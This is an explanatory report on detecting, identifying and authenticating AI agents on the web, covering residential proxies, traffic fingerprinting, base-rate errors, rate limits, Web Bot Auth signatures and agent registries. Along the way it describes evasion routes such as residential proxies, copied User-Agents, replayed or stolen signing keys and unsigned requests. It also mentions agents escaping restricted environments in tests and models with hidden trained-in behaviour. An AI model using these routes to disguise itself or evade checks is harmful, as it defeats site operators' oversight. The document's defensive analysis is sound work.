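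In July, the FBI seized hundreds of domains associated with NetNut. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) estimates that the network contained at least two million devices worldwide. NetNut's parent, Alarum Technologies, is an Israeli company listed on an American stock exchange, and its lawyer promised to cooperate fully with investigators, according to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2026).

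Nokia found that the American share of residential proxy traffic fell sharply and stayed down after the action against IPIDEA, while Brazil and the rest of Latin America made up much of the difference. That helps American websites that screen visitors by country and probably hurts Brazilian ones. The networks as a whole returned to their earlier size within weeks. One reason, which Google observed, is that operators that lose devices buy capacity from their competitors and resell it. Removing every infected device would not end the trade either, because some householders have agreed to take part.

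### Four hard cases

The table applies the six tests to four cases, from the point of view of the destination site's country. In the Virginia case, an American firm downloads an open-weight model, which its developer has published for anyone to run, and uses it on an American site. In the last case, the operator has rented the household's connection.

| Test | Australian uses a US company's agent on an Australian site | US firm runs a Chinese open-weight model in Virginia | US developer's agent reaches a US government site through a Portuguese web archive | Agent's requests leave through a home in the destination country |
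|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source address | Domestic if the agent runs on the user's computer; otherwise depends on the cloud browser | Domestic | Foreign | Domestic |
| Computer running the agent | Same as above, unless there is a relay | Domestic | Unknown without the archive's or operator's logs | Unknown |
| Model | Usually foreign | Domestic | Probably domestic | Unknown |
| Developer | Foreign | Foreign | Domestic | Unknown |
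| Operator | Foreign | Domestic | Probably domestic | Unknown |
| User | Domestic | Domestic | Probably domestic | Unknown |

An Australian shop that refused every foreign-operated agent would turn away Australian customers who use them. For consumer protection, these customers' purchases are domestic, whatever route the requests take. But an agent may send a customer's details to a model in the United States, which would make data protection a cross-border matter.

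In the Virginia case, only the model's developer is foreign, and it has no control over the agent. A security agency might still worry that the developer had trained hidden behaviour into the model, and inspecting the agent's source address would not show whether it had. The practical way to restrict the model would be to give orders to the American firm, which is subject to American law.

The address test fails in opposite directions in the remaining two cases. Blocking Portuguese addresses would have stopped the requests that came through Arquivo.pt, but an investigator who relied on the address would have looked for a culprit in Portugal. Requests from the household connection would get past the same block. They would also look the same as requests from a resident's own agent working in a browser at home, so a site could not use the address alone to refuse one and admit the other.

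For most purposes, the most useful test of whether an agent is foreign is where its operator is based, because the operator can change what the agent does, answer questions about it and pay for damage. However, the operator's location is seldom visible to the destination site.

### Harari's immigrants without visas

The historian Yuval Noah Harari told leaders at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026 that their countries would soon face an immigration crisis involving millions of AIs, which could "travel at the speed of light without any need of visas". The Christian Post's *Historian Yuval Harari warns AI will take over religion, law and jobs* (2026) quotes him as saying that they would bring benefits, such as AI doctors and teachers, but would also take jobs and change every country's culture. In the World Economic Forum's recording of the session, *An Honest Conversation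 on AI and Humanity* (2026), he adds that they would probably be loyal to a company or government in China or the United States.

The comparison between an agent and a foreign traveller works less well at the border. A border officer deals with one traveller at a time, who carries a state-issued passport. The officer can compare the face with the photograph, look up the name, ask about the purpose of the visit and limit the stay. A network operator at the boundary sees an encrypted connection between two addresses. No state has vouched for the agent, and there is no face to compare, since thousands of copies of one model can run at once. The purpose of the visit is in the user's instruction, which stays with the agent's operator.

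Turning back an agent is also less effective than turning back a traveller, because the agent can try again through another relay within seconds. In many cases, as in the hotel booking, nothing resembling an agent crosses the border.

People would also invite many of the AI agents Harari describes as immigrants. A patient who consults an American AI doctor is buying a foreign service, and governments already have rules for foreign services that do not depend on border checks. His point about loyalty is stronger, because the company that controls an agent can change the agent's behaviour in every country at once. But requiring a visa would not reveal an agent's loyalty.

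## Telling agents apart from people and other software

A website that cannot see who operates an agent may still try detection, which means judging from the features of traffic whether it is automated or comes from an AI agent. The result is always an estimate, whereas a signed request gives the site a cryptographic proof to check.

### Automated, agent or harmful

Whether traffic is automated, whether it comes from an AI agent and whether it is harmful are separate questions. A price scraper is automated but not an AI agent. An AI agent that books a hotel room brings the hotel a paying guest. A thief who types stolen passwords into a login page by hand does harm without any automation. Cloudflare's *The bot-dominated Internet* says that most automated traffic serves legitimate purposes, such as search and monitoring.

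Even people and software are no longer easy to tell apart. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) describes a chief executive whose browser summarises the news, a fan who automates a ticket purchase for when sales open at night, and a visually impaired person who uses a screen reader. All three are using the web for themselves, but their activity may look unusual to a system designed around manual mouse use.

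Many detectors still use only two labels, human and bot. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) tested four such detectors on 1,025 sessions in which Anthropic's Claude controlled a Chrome browser. Three of them labelled 30–39% of these sessions human. When the researchers added "agent" as a third label, their detectors identified the agents perfectly in all 30 test runs.

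The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because the human sessions came from people solving CAPTCHAs, while the agents filled in forms and read Wikipedia, and the bots were simulated. The detectors also recognised traces of Playwright, a tool that lets programs control a browser, rather than signs of a model's reasoning, so they might label an ordinary Playwright script an "agent" too. The experiment is good evidence that a human-or-bot detector misses many agents, but it doesn't show whether a site can tell an agent from a script.

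### What a website can measure

The simplest signal is the User-Agent line, which the sender fills in. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft internet standard, points out that anyone can copy another agent's User-Agent. Honest agents may also look like ordinary browsers, because many run on Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, and may need to identify as Chromium for pages to display properly.

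*FP-Agent* tested seven browsing agents against Cloudflare's free bot controls, which stopped only Manus. Cloudflare lists Manus as a verified bot, so the block probably worked because Manus had identified itself. The test did not cover Cloudflare's paid products.

Address reputation is a score based on what a source address has done before and what kind of network it belongs to. It can expose an agent in a data centre but does little to identify which agent it is. According to Meunier and Major, a cloud company publishes its address ranges, an agent's operator republishes some of them as its own, and little ties the addresses to the business renting them. An agent in its user's own browser, or behind a residential proxy, has the reputation of a home connection.

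A site can also check the greeting that a visitor's software sends before encryption starts, which lists the encryption methods and options the software supports. Systems called JA3 and JA4 condense this list into a short code, known as a TLS fingerprint, that describes the software that opened the connection. A site can use the code to catch a simple script that claims to be Chrome, but not an agent that controls a real copy of Chrome, because that agent sends Chrome's greeting.

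In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured how well such signals identify visitors. They sent six agents through a seven-page test site 30 times each, and compared them with 30 people and three traditional crawlers. A classifier that used only features of the connection identified the visitor correctly 76.7% of the time. It never recognised Google's Gemini agent, whose connections looked almost identical to those of Claude and ChatGPT. A classifier that used only the HTTP headers (the lines of information sent with each request) was 82% accurate, but it never recognised Gemini either. Both were good at recognising people, but they may have partly learned to recognise the laptop, because all 30 participants used the same one to protect their privacy.

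Scripts on a web page can also ask the browser for details such as its screen size, fonts and time zone. These describe the machine, so an agent running on a customer's computer reports that computer's details. In *FP-Agent*, three agents produced identical details on the same MacBook. Using browser details alone, the classifier sorted the seven agents and a group of 56 students with an F1 score of 0.82. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real cases a detector catches with the share of its labels that are right. No student's browser details matched an agent's, but the students used their own computers and the agents ran on a handful of others. *FP-Agent* cautions that such matches could happen in practice.

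Behaviour separates the agents much better. A site can record how quickly requests follow one another, which pages a visitor opens and in what order, and how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse. In *FP-Agent*, the students typed more slowly and much less evenly than the agents. They also moved the pointer across the page, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to where they clicked. With these features the F1 score rose to 0.999. Kang and colleagues reached 100% accuracy from behaviour, but they excluded the crawlers, which run no scripts and so leave no mouse or typing data. The intervals between requests were less informative alone, particularly for identifying people, where the F1 score was only 0.54.

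Near-perfect scores like these depend on testing a detector on the tasks it was trained on. The three tasks in *FP-Agent* were booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. When the researchers trained the classifier on two and tested it on the third, the score from behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser details raised it above 0.93, but those details came from the same few machines in training and testing, so a real website could expect a lower score.

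Behavioural detection also takes time. Accuracy in *FP-Agent* levelled off after about three minutes with behaviour alone, or one minute with browser details added. Most agents finished their tasks within three minutes, so a hotel might not be confident that a visitor was an agent until about the time the booking went through.

A site that is unsure whether a visitor is a person can set a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software, such as picking out the photographs that contain a bus. Passing is weak evidence that the visitor is a person, because the puzzle tests only one skill at one moment. AI models can now solve many of these puzzles, and if an agent works in its user's browser, the user may be there to solve them. A person who cannot see the pictures may fail, so failing is also weak evidence that the visitor is software.

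Some researchers have also tried to identify the model behind an agent. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models carry out tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon, and recorded their clicks, scrolling and timing. Their classifier recognised the best-identified model with an F1 score of 0.96. All 14 models used the same harness, the software that connects a model to a browser. When the classifier was trained on one harness and tested on another, its performance fell to near chance. Training it on both recovered most of the loss, with average scores of 0.74 to 0.81.

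This seriously limits attribution, because operators can choose or write their own harness. Even a correct answer would identify only the model and, through it, the developer, and in the UK AI Security Institute's stray tests the developer was not the operator.

### What a network operator can see

The operator of a network between the agent and the site sees much less than the site does, because encryption hides the User-Agent, the pages and the mouse movements. The operator sees only the IP addresses, usually the domain name, the opening message that yields a TLS fingerprint, and the size, direction and timing of each packet.

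Packet sizes and timing reveal a lot about traffic even when it is encrypted. Chatbots usually send a reply piece by piece as the model writes it, and encryption hides the words but largely preserves their length. Agents add other patterns. For instance, an agent that makes pictures may send a short text, pause while it generates the image, and then send a large burst of data.

*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng et al., 2025) used such patterns to identify which of 50 agents a person was using. Its system, AgentPrint, had an F1 score of 0.87 when it had been trained on every agent in the test, and typically stayed above 0.80 when the test included agents it had not been trained on. The researchers then tried to infer people's occupations from the agents they used. For 49 real participants, the system's top three predictions from 12 occupational groups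 included the right one 69% of the time. A network operator that looks for agents can therefore learn a good deal about its customers.

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, covers 60,000 encrypted sessions with ten models and 2,838 tasks carried out by teams of agents. The classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy and which of ten types of task was involved with up to 90.7%. The test conditions made this considerably easier, because the researchers ran the models on their own server, every session belonged to one of the ten models, and the classifier received each session already separated from other traffic. An internet provider would first have to find the sessions among its customers' video calls, downloads and ordinary browsing.

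Neither experiment tried to recognise harmful activity, which governments probably care about most. For *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded the encrypted traffic of 3,114 agent runs, including attacks in a closed test environment, and tested 13 existing methods of telling malicious runs from harmless ones. All 13 were more than 90% accurate. However, the test set had 189 harmless runs and 20 malicious ones, so a method that never flagged anything would also have been 90% accurate. Seven of the 13 caught fewer than half of the malicious runs.

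Four of the methods caught nearly every attempt to break into a website, which involves distinctive scanning. They caught none of the runs in which an agent wrote malicious code or tried to get out of a restricted environment, because those look like ordinary programming from outside. One of the better methods, Deep Fingerprinting, caught 17 of the 20 malicious runs and wrongly flagged two of the 189 harmless ones.

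Which connection the network operator can observe also matters. In the hotel booking, AgentPrint would suit the link between the phone in Brazil and the agent's operator in the United States. Japan's network boundary carries only the traffic between the content delivery network and the hotel, which may combine many visitors' requests. None of these experiments recorded traffic there. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved agents inside companies, lists further drawbacks of the approach: someone has to capture traffic on the right path and train a model for each agent and provider, and the result is a probability that does not identify the user.

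### Why most alarms can be false

The share of a detector's flags that are wrong depends heavily on how rare its target is. Suppose a country's networks carry one billion requests a day, 2% of them from agents. A detector that catches 95% of the agents' requests and wrongly flags 1% of everything else would flag 19 million agent requests and 9.8 million others, so about a third of its flags would be wrong. If a detector with the same error rates looked for harmful requests, which make up 0.01% of the total, it would flag 95,000 harmful requests and about 10 million others, so about 99% of its flags would be wrong.

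| Hypothetical day of one billion requests | Looking for agents | Looking for harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Requests of the kind sought | 20 million | 100,000 |
| Correctly flagged (95%) | 19 million | 95,000 |
| Wrongly flagged (1% of the rest) | 9.8 million | about 10 million |
| Share of flags that are right | 66% | 0.9% |

A third of the flags for agents are wrong, which might be tolerable if a flag leads only to an extra check. Among the flags for harmful requests, more than 99 in 100 are wrong, because 1% of a billion requests is far more than the number of harmful ones. For half of those flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 10,000. The 2% share for agents is also probably too high. If agents sent 0.2% of requests, the share that Packer found among website visitors, only 16% of the flags for agents would be right.

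A single website can be in a much better position. If password thieves made 10% of the 100,000 login attempts on the hotel's website, the same detector would correctly flag 9,500 attempts and wrongly flag 900, so 91% of its flags would be right. The hotel can also respond mildly, by emailing the customer a code, and a customer who has trouble can phone. A network operator at the national boundary can do little except slow or drop the connection, and the person at the other end may see only a page that fails to load. The errors would also affect some people more than others, since someone whose screen reader or company network looks unusual could be flagged every day.

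A detector can make fewer false accusations by flagging only the clearest cases, but it then misses most of the others. *Whisper Leak*, a Microsoft study (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), tested whether questions about the legality of money laundering could be recognised from the encrypted replies of 28 models. It then projected the results to a network with 10,000 other conversations for every one on that subject. For 17 models, every flag would be right if the detector caught only between 5% and 20% of the target conversations. If it had to catch half, every flag would still be right for eight of those models, but at most about one in ten would be right for the other nine. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, fewer than one in 100 would be right even if the detector caught only 5%.

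These figures are extrapolations from smaller tests, and the researchers advise reading them conservatively. They still suggest that the method is better suited to singling out a few people for investigation than to keeping harmful agents out. A state could accept missing most of its targets when choosing whom to investigate, but not when trying to block harmful agents, where it would also have to tolerate a great many false alarms.

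### Limits that apply to everyone

A site can avoid much of this guesswork by limiting what any visitor may do, whether person, agent or script. It might cap searches per minute, failed logins per account or the rooms one customer can hold without paying. These limits directly address the strain or damage, so the site does not need to recognise an agent. They also do not affect a customer who uses an agent to book one room.

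The US Department of Education could have slowed the flood of requests in June 2026 with a rate limit, a cap on requests over a given time, without knowing that agents were causing it. But a limit on the Portuguese archive's addresses would also have slowed people using the archive as intended.

Limits can also make an imperfect detector less risky to use. *Verifiable Agentic Traffic Class* (2026) proposes that networks prioritize agent traffic, which gives senders of other traffic a reason to disguise it as an agent's. In simulations, the classifier was about 90% accurate against impostors and rarely turned away a genuine agent. The proposal adds a rate cap to limit how much undetected impostors can gain.

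Rate limits do little against an attack that needs few requests. No sensible cap would have stopped the 13 attack requests to Library and Archives Canada. The site has to restrict what a request may do, such as by requiring a login for non-public files, and fix its security flaws.

Activity spread over many addresses is harder to detect, because sites commonly count requests by source address. If 10,000 addresses send 20 requests each, the site receives 200,000 requests and no address stands out. A much lower limit per address would block innocent visitors, since an office or a mobile network can put many people behind one address. Sites that require a login can count requests by account instead. A site can also cap the total use of a function that takes a lot of computing power, such as a database search, but this delays every visitor who uses it.

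Cloudflare describes a trilemma in which a rate-limiting system can have at most two of three properties: decentralisation, anonymity and accountability. The open web is decentralised and lets people visit sites anonymously, so a site often cannot hold anyone to a limit. Limiting each operator would solve much of this problem if the site could recognise the same operator behind different addresses. Meunier and Major give this as one reason for agents to identify themselves. They add that a valid signature does not show whether an agent is benign, so a site would need to limit signed traffic as well.

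## Signed requests: agents that identify themselves

An operator that wants websites to recognise its agent can sign the agent's requests. It generates two mathematically linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign requests, and it publishes the public key, which anyone can use to check a signature but not to forge one.

Web Bot Auth is a draft standard for signing requests from AI agents, crawlers and other bots. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is developing it from a draft by Meunier and Major, who work for Cloudflare and Google. The standard is meant to let a site recognize a party it has dealt with before, even if the two have never made any arrangement. Signing requests and checking signatures are both optional.

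### How Web Bot Auth works

Suppose the operator of the hotel-booking agent adopts Web Bot Auth.

1. The operator publishes its public key in a key directory, a small file at a fixed location on its own domain.
2. For each request, the operator's software chooses which parts to sign. These must include the hotel's domain name or the full address of the page, and also the web address that leads to the operator's key.
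3. The software signs those parts with the private key and adds three headers to the request. Signature contains the signature itself, Signature-Input lists what it covers, and Signature-Agent gives the address that leads to the key.
4. The hotel, or more likely its content delivery network, fetches the key from that address or uses a copy it saved earlier.
5. It checks the signature and then applies the hotel's own policy, which might be to admit the agent, limit its requests or block it.

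With invented names and shortened codes, a signed request could look like this:

```
GET /rooms/availability HTTP/1.1
Host: hotel.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://operator.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "@method" "@path"
                 "signature-agent";key="sig1");
                 created=1796464800;
                 expires=1796464860;
                 keyid="kX3f...9Qw";
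                 tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:mB7t...Zg==:
```

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `sig1` | A label that links the three headers, since a request can carry several signatures |
| `@authority`, `@method`, `@path` | The signature covers the hotel's domain name, the type of request (GET, which fetches a page) and the page |
| `signature-agent` | The signature also covers the operator's address, so nobody can swap in another |
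| `created` | The time of signing, in seconds since the start of 1970: here, 10:00 UTC on 5 December 2026 |
| `expires` | When the signature stops being valid: here, one minute later |
| `keyid` | A code computed from the public key, which shows the site which key to use |
| `tag` | A marker for Web Bot Auth, because the same signing method has other uses |

The check fails if anyone changes a signed part of the request in transit. If a site cannot complete the check, for instance because the operator's directory is offline, Meunier and Major recommend treating the request as "unverified" rather than as a pass or a fail.

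The signature does not depend on the source address. A VPN or residential proxy normally passes the encrypted connection along unopened, so the hotel could recognise the operator whether the request came from Ireland or from a rented home connection in Osaka. Relays like urlquery and Arquivo.pt instead open the page themselves with a new request. Even if OpenAI's stray agents had signed everything they sent to Arquivo.pt, the US Department of Education would have received unsigned requests from Portugal.

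A cloud browser can add a second signature that covers the agent's own. The hotel could then recognise both the agent's operator and the company running the browser in Ireland. The second signature shows that the browser forwarded a request with the agent's signature, but not that the operator authorised the browser to act on its behalf.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at the given address signed the listed parts of the message. As Meunier and Major note, it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone has authorised the request. A criminal can buy a domain, publish a key and sign every request correctly. In the hotel's case, the signature would not show that the guest in Brazil had asked for the room. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes that an ordinary script can use an agent's authenticated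 identity, so a signature does not show that an AI model is involved either.

Sites also need to be careful about how they link keys to addresses. At an IETF meeting in November 2025, Jonathan Hoyland warned that anyone can host somebody else's public key at their own address. The reverse mistake is possible if a site stores keys without recording where it found them. An attacker could visit under its own address, so that the site saves its key, and then sign with the same key while naming OpenAI's address. The site would find a matching key and attribute the request to OpenAI. OpenAI could not detect this, because the site would never have contacted OpenAI's directory. The draft therefore requires sites to store each key together with its address.

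One signature can also cover millions of users. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes how websites see the agent service but not the person behind it. If one customer of a booking agent makes fraudulent reservations, a hotel that blocks the operator also turns away the agent's other customers. Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) reports that sites can now use a "Hashed User ID" to act against a single account behind a shared agent. An unnamed coalition is taking agent identity to the IETF, but the working group's charter excludes authenticating users.

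### Copied signatures, stolen keys and new names

Someone who obtains a signed request can send it again, which is called a replay. Encryption stops the networks in between from reading the signature, but a dishonest employee of the hotel's content delivery network might copy it from a log. The copy works only at the same site and only until it expires. But if the only part of the request the operator signed is the hotel's domain name, a thief can take the signature from a price check and attach it to a booking form. Signing the page and the type of request, as in the example, prevents this. To protect the contents of a form, the operator must also sign a code computed from them, a step the draft leaves optional.

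Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours. That gives anyone who copies a signature a long time to reuse it. *Hosted Key Directories for Web Bot Auth* (Singh, 2026) uses 60 seconds by default. A site can also refuse repeated requests by recording a nonce, a number that the agent uses only once. But none of the sites and services that Singh observed checked nonces for replays, so a short lifetime was the only real protection there.

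Anyone who steals the private key can make new signatures. The operator can remove the matching public key from its directory, but it cannot alert the sites that saved a copy. The draft's sample directory lets sites keep copies for a day, so the stolen key could still work for a day after the public key is removed. Singh recommends a limit of minutes for directories that many operators share.

Routine key replacement, called rotation, is easier. The operator publishes the new key beside the old one, which it later removes. Sites recognise the operator by its address, so the operator keeps its reputation when the key changes.

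An operator can escape a bad reputation by moving to a new address. Meunier and Major say that the protocol doesn't prevent this and is meant for honest clients that want to be recognized. A list of blocked addresses is therefore weak, since a new domain costs a few dollars. A list of accepted addresses is much stronger, because an operator that abandons its address loses its place on the list.

### Limits without names: Anonymous Bot Authentication

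Signatures let a site follow one operator from visit to visit, and sites could compare their records. Rescorla and Barnes propose Anonymous Bot Authentication to avoid this. It shows a site that an agent belongs to an approved group but not which member it is.

An anchor is an organisation that decides who belongs to the group. Its published policy might require an operator to be a registered company, hold a domain name or pay $100. A moderator, either the site itself or a service working for it, decides which anchors to accept and how many requests to allow.

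1. The operator registers with an anchor. If it meets the policy, the anchor issues an endorsement, a signed statement that the agent keeps.
2. On its first visit to a new site, the agent proves to the moderator that it has a valid endorsement without showing it. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else.
3. The proof contains a code tied to the moderator's domain and the current time period. If the agent tries to use the same endorsement there again in that period, the same code appears and the moderator can refuse. The code at another moderator would be different, so the two cannot use it to link the agent's visits.
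4. The moderator issues a credential with a usage limit. The agent presents it on later visits until it reaches the limit.

The separate credential avoids the heavy computation of a general zero-knowledge proof for every page. It also allows a separate limit for each agent. Suppose an anchor has endorsed 500 agents and the hotel allows each one 1,000 requests a day. If one agent tried to send 200,000, only 1,000 would get through, and the hotel would not learn which of the 500 it was.

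The system therefore cannot support lists of individual bots to allow or deny. The hotel would need something to compare with the list, but all 500 agents look the same. It can refuse the whole anchor, but that also blocks the other 499 agents. It could complain to the anchor, but the credential gives it no way to identify which agent misbehaved. If an anchor endorsed only one operator, the hotel could recognise that operator, but the operator would no longer be anonymous. Rescorla and Barnes deliberately accept the loss of lists because they want to make it harder for sites to discriminate against particular bots.

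The limits also have weaknesses. If an anchor's checks are lax and cost little to pass, one operator can register many times and get many allowances. Two operators that visit different sites can also pool their allowances. As with any rate limit, an attack that needs only a few requests gets through. Rescorla and Barnes warn that their design has not yet had significant security analysis. They also found an apparent flaw in the scheme it builds on. That scheme seems to leave the moderator's identity out of the code in step 3, which might stop an agent from reusing an endorsement at other sites.

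### Accountable bots or new gatekeepers

The two designs come from a dispute within the IETF about whether websites should be able to identify bots at all. According to the IETF's July 2025 minutes, Mark Nottingham of Cloudflare presented the original case for identification in Madrid, based on the weaknesses of User-Agents and published address lists. Supporters also expect signatures to help honest bots. A small crawler that rents a cloud server may inherit the bad reputation of the server's previous customer, and a signature would let the crawler build its own reputation.

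The IETF approved the working group's charter on 23 October 2025 (*Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, 2025). Twelve days later, at a meeting in Montréal, so many participants questioned the purpose of the work that the chairs set aside the detailed proposals. The IETF's minutes of that meeting (2025) set out the objections. Daniel Gillmor gave the example of Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, using a bot to check what prices an anonymous shopper would see. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can show it different prices or block it. Rescorla wanted to protect sites from heavy traffic without letting them single out particular bots. Alissa Cooper doubted that identity was a good stand-in for behaviour, and worried about independent operators with few resources, saying that commercial ones "will be just fine".

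Gillmor also feared that sites and evasive bots would keep fighting, and that the main effect would be a fast lane for rich companies. Nottingham acknowledged a risk of centralisation as established bots build reputations. One of the chairs, David Schinazi, conceded that many people in the room disagreed with the charter.

The charter's wording had already softened on this point. An earlier version, *DRAFT Charter*, stated that the architecture "should not introduce any new 'choke points'" around the identity of bots. Under the approved text, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, the group should consider the burden on bots and websites, "taking care to avoid architectural bottlenecks". That sentence does not mention identity, and taking care to avoid bottlenecks is a weaker obligation than not introducing them. Both versions require the group to address the effects on the openness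 of the web.

The approved charter also dropped the earlier version's first reason for identifying bots, which was that regulation may require automated systems to be transparent. Meunier and Major still list that reason first.

In the IETF's record of the vote on *Web Bot Auth* (2025), Paul Wouters, a member of the steering group that approves IETF standards, asked why a web server should have to process information from a possibly malicious bot when the bot could be made to seek permission first. His approach would put more of the work on bots, while Gillmor and Cooper feared that small operators already faced too much work.

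Much of the disagreement is about how sites will treat unsigned requests. Meunier and Major write that a site can learn nothing about the sender from a missing signature and has no grounds to treat the request differently. A technical standard cannot enforce that, and some advice already contradicts it. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, recommends "No signature, no entry" when an agent asks for something consequential. Ordinary customers do not sign their requests, so a site can apply this rule only where it expects agents. The briefing also recommends limits on the actions themselves, to cover agents that arrive without a signature.

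A rule like this would be hardest on small operators. Someone who runs an agent on a home computer may have no website where they can publish a key. Singh proposes that companies host key directories for many operators, each of which would keep its own private key. Singh builds such a system and so has an interest in the idea, but small operators do face this problem. Under the proposal, an operator would lose its identity whenever its host went offline. At least one major verification programme also treats all the keys in a directory as one agent, so one abusive customer could get the others blocked. Giving each customer a separate subdomain would avoid this.

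Anonymous Bot Authentication also has gatekeepers, called anchors, which decide who gets an endorsement. Rescorla and Barnes want bots to need only a few anchors or a few common policies, and they suggest that a large content delivery network could act as its own anchor. Meunier of Cloudflare co-wrote the architecture their proposal builds on. In *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative*, Montti (2026) reports that Google, Shopify and browser makers are backing PACT, a related Cloudflare project for anonymous tokens.

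The anonymous design still protects the Consumer Reports bot better, because a shop could not identify it by its credential. But the shop might recognise the bot by its IP address or behaviour, and could still show all bots different prices from those it shows people. Anonymous limits would probably be enough for a site whose main problem is too much traffic. A site that wants to know who broke into it needs something closer to a signature, which helps only if the attacker signed its requests.

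### Draft status and adoption

The charter required the group to send the steering group two kinds of specification by 30 April 2026, one for authenticating bots and one for conveying more information about them. Guidance for running the system was due on 31 August. The group delivered none of the three on time. The IETF's April 2026 agenda shows that the group was still discussing what the technology was for in the month the specifications were due. The July agenda allotted 40 minutes each to the signature draft and the anonymous proposal.

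On 1 September, the group adopted the signature draft of Meunier and Major as its official starting point, though it is not yet a finished standard. The latest version dates from the same day and expires on 5 March 2027 unless it is updated. Anonymous Bot Authentication was still an individual proposal in its July version. So was the IETF draft *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), which addresses the second deadline with a file in which an agent's operator describes its identity, purpose and expected rate of requests.

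Companies started using signatures long before the group adopted a draft. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, found that only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Six of the 30 used browser-like User-Agents and home or local IP addresses, which makes their traffic look human. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* also lists Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, as signing requests by default. It includes Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai among the companies that check signatures, but describes the technology as still niche on the open web.

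Meta's Muse agent began signing some requests around 12 October without an announcement, but few carried a signature by the end of the month, according to a DataDome finding reported in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026). Muse accounts for more than half of recognised agent requests, so most recognised agent traffic was probably still unsigned. If Meta signed all of Muse's requests, most of that traffic could be signed within days.

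Adoption among websites is harder to judge. Cloudflare can check signatures for the sites behind it without their installing anything, so a very large number of sites could use them, but many of them may not treat signed agents any differently. Compatibility is also a problem. Singh found in July that at least one major verifier accepted only an older format of the Signature-Agent header, so an operator that follows the current draft exactly may fail the check.

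*FP-Agent* identifies a more basic limit, which is that voluntary schemes do not work on agents that choose not to identify themselves.

### Using signatures at a border

Neither system identifies an operator's nationality. A site that uses Web Bot Auth could accept only certain domains, but a domain's ending often doesn't show its owner's country. Many AI companies, for example, use .ai, which belongs to Anguilla. Someone would have to match each domain to a company, perhaps through a government registry. The proposed description file could be extended to include the operator's country, but operators would report this themselves.

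An anchor could do the checking instead. Suppose a Japanese anchor endorsed only companies registered in Japan. A site that accepted only this anchor would learn that the operator was registered in Japan and almost nothing else about it. An American operator with a Japanese subsidiary might still qualify, so the anchor would have to decide whether registration or control mattered.

| Aim | With Web Bot Auth | With Anonymous Bot Authentication |
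|---|---|---|
| Admit operators from chosen countries | Accept domains that someone has matched to companies there | Accept anchors that check the country |
| Shut out one foreign operator | Block its domain, until it moves to another | Only the anchor can do this, by refusing to endorse it |
| Limit one foreign operator's requests | Set a limit for its domain | Set a limit for each credential |
| Trace an attack | Start with the domain, if the attacker signed | Start with the anchor, which cannot tell whose credential it was |

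A state could not apply any of this by inspecting traffic at its network boundary, because the signatures and credentials are inside the encrypted connection. It would have to give orders to sites, content delivery networks or anchors. In the hotel booking, an American company would probably check the signature in Dublin for a hotel in Japan. Japan could most easily regulate that check through the hotel, which chooses the policy.

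Lists of accepted domains would also favour the largest foreign companies. If Meta and OpenAI, which dominate recognised agent traffic, signed all their requests, a hotel could accept only those two and would have little reason to investigate an unknown operator from Kenya, or even a small one from Osaka. A hostile foreign operator could leave its requests unsigned and use a residential proxy in Japan.

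## Registries and customer checks: naming the party behind an agent

A website can learn only a key and a web address from a valid signature. Suppose the hotel in Japan receives 40 false bookings, all signed with a key published at operator.example. It can block that address, but to recover its losses it needs the name of a person or company, a country where it can sue them, and somewhere to send the claim. Somebody must therefore have checked who holds the key, and that information must still be correct on the day of the bookings, because the key may have been stolen or the company may have closed since the check.

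An agent operator's domain registrar, cloud host and payment company already have customer records, but they checked the operator for their own purposes and generally have no duty to share the results with an outsider such as a hotel. A registry would hold a record of each agent that outsiders could consult. Another approach is to require companies that sell to operators, especially cloud hosts, to verify their customers and keep the results for the authorities.

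### What an identity record would hold

In June 2024, Alan Chan and colleagues made an early proposal, in *IDs for AI Systems*, to give each instance of an AI system an identifier, even if the instance is a single chat session. Information attached to the identifier would tell people, for example, whom to contact to shut the instance down. Later work has focused more on delegation, which is giving an agent the power to act for somebody. In January 2025, Tobin South and colleagues proposed linking three digital tokens: one for the user, one for the agent, and one setting out what the user has authorised.

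A record that combined these ideas might look like this for the hotel booking:

| Entry | Example | Who can vouch for it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Registered name, country and company number | A company register |
| User | The guest's name, or a code that stands for it | The operator, which holds the account |
| Delegated powers | Book one room for up to 40,000 yen, before midnight | The user |
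| Contact | An address for complaints and legal papers | The operator, if someone tests that it answers |
| Revocation | Whether the key and the powers are still valid | The issuer of the record |

The contact entry can affect how soon a warning reaches the right people. OpenAI's warning about the Medicare portal sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox meant for tips from the public.

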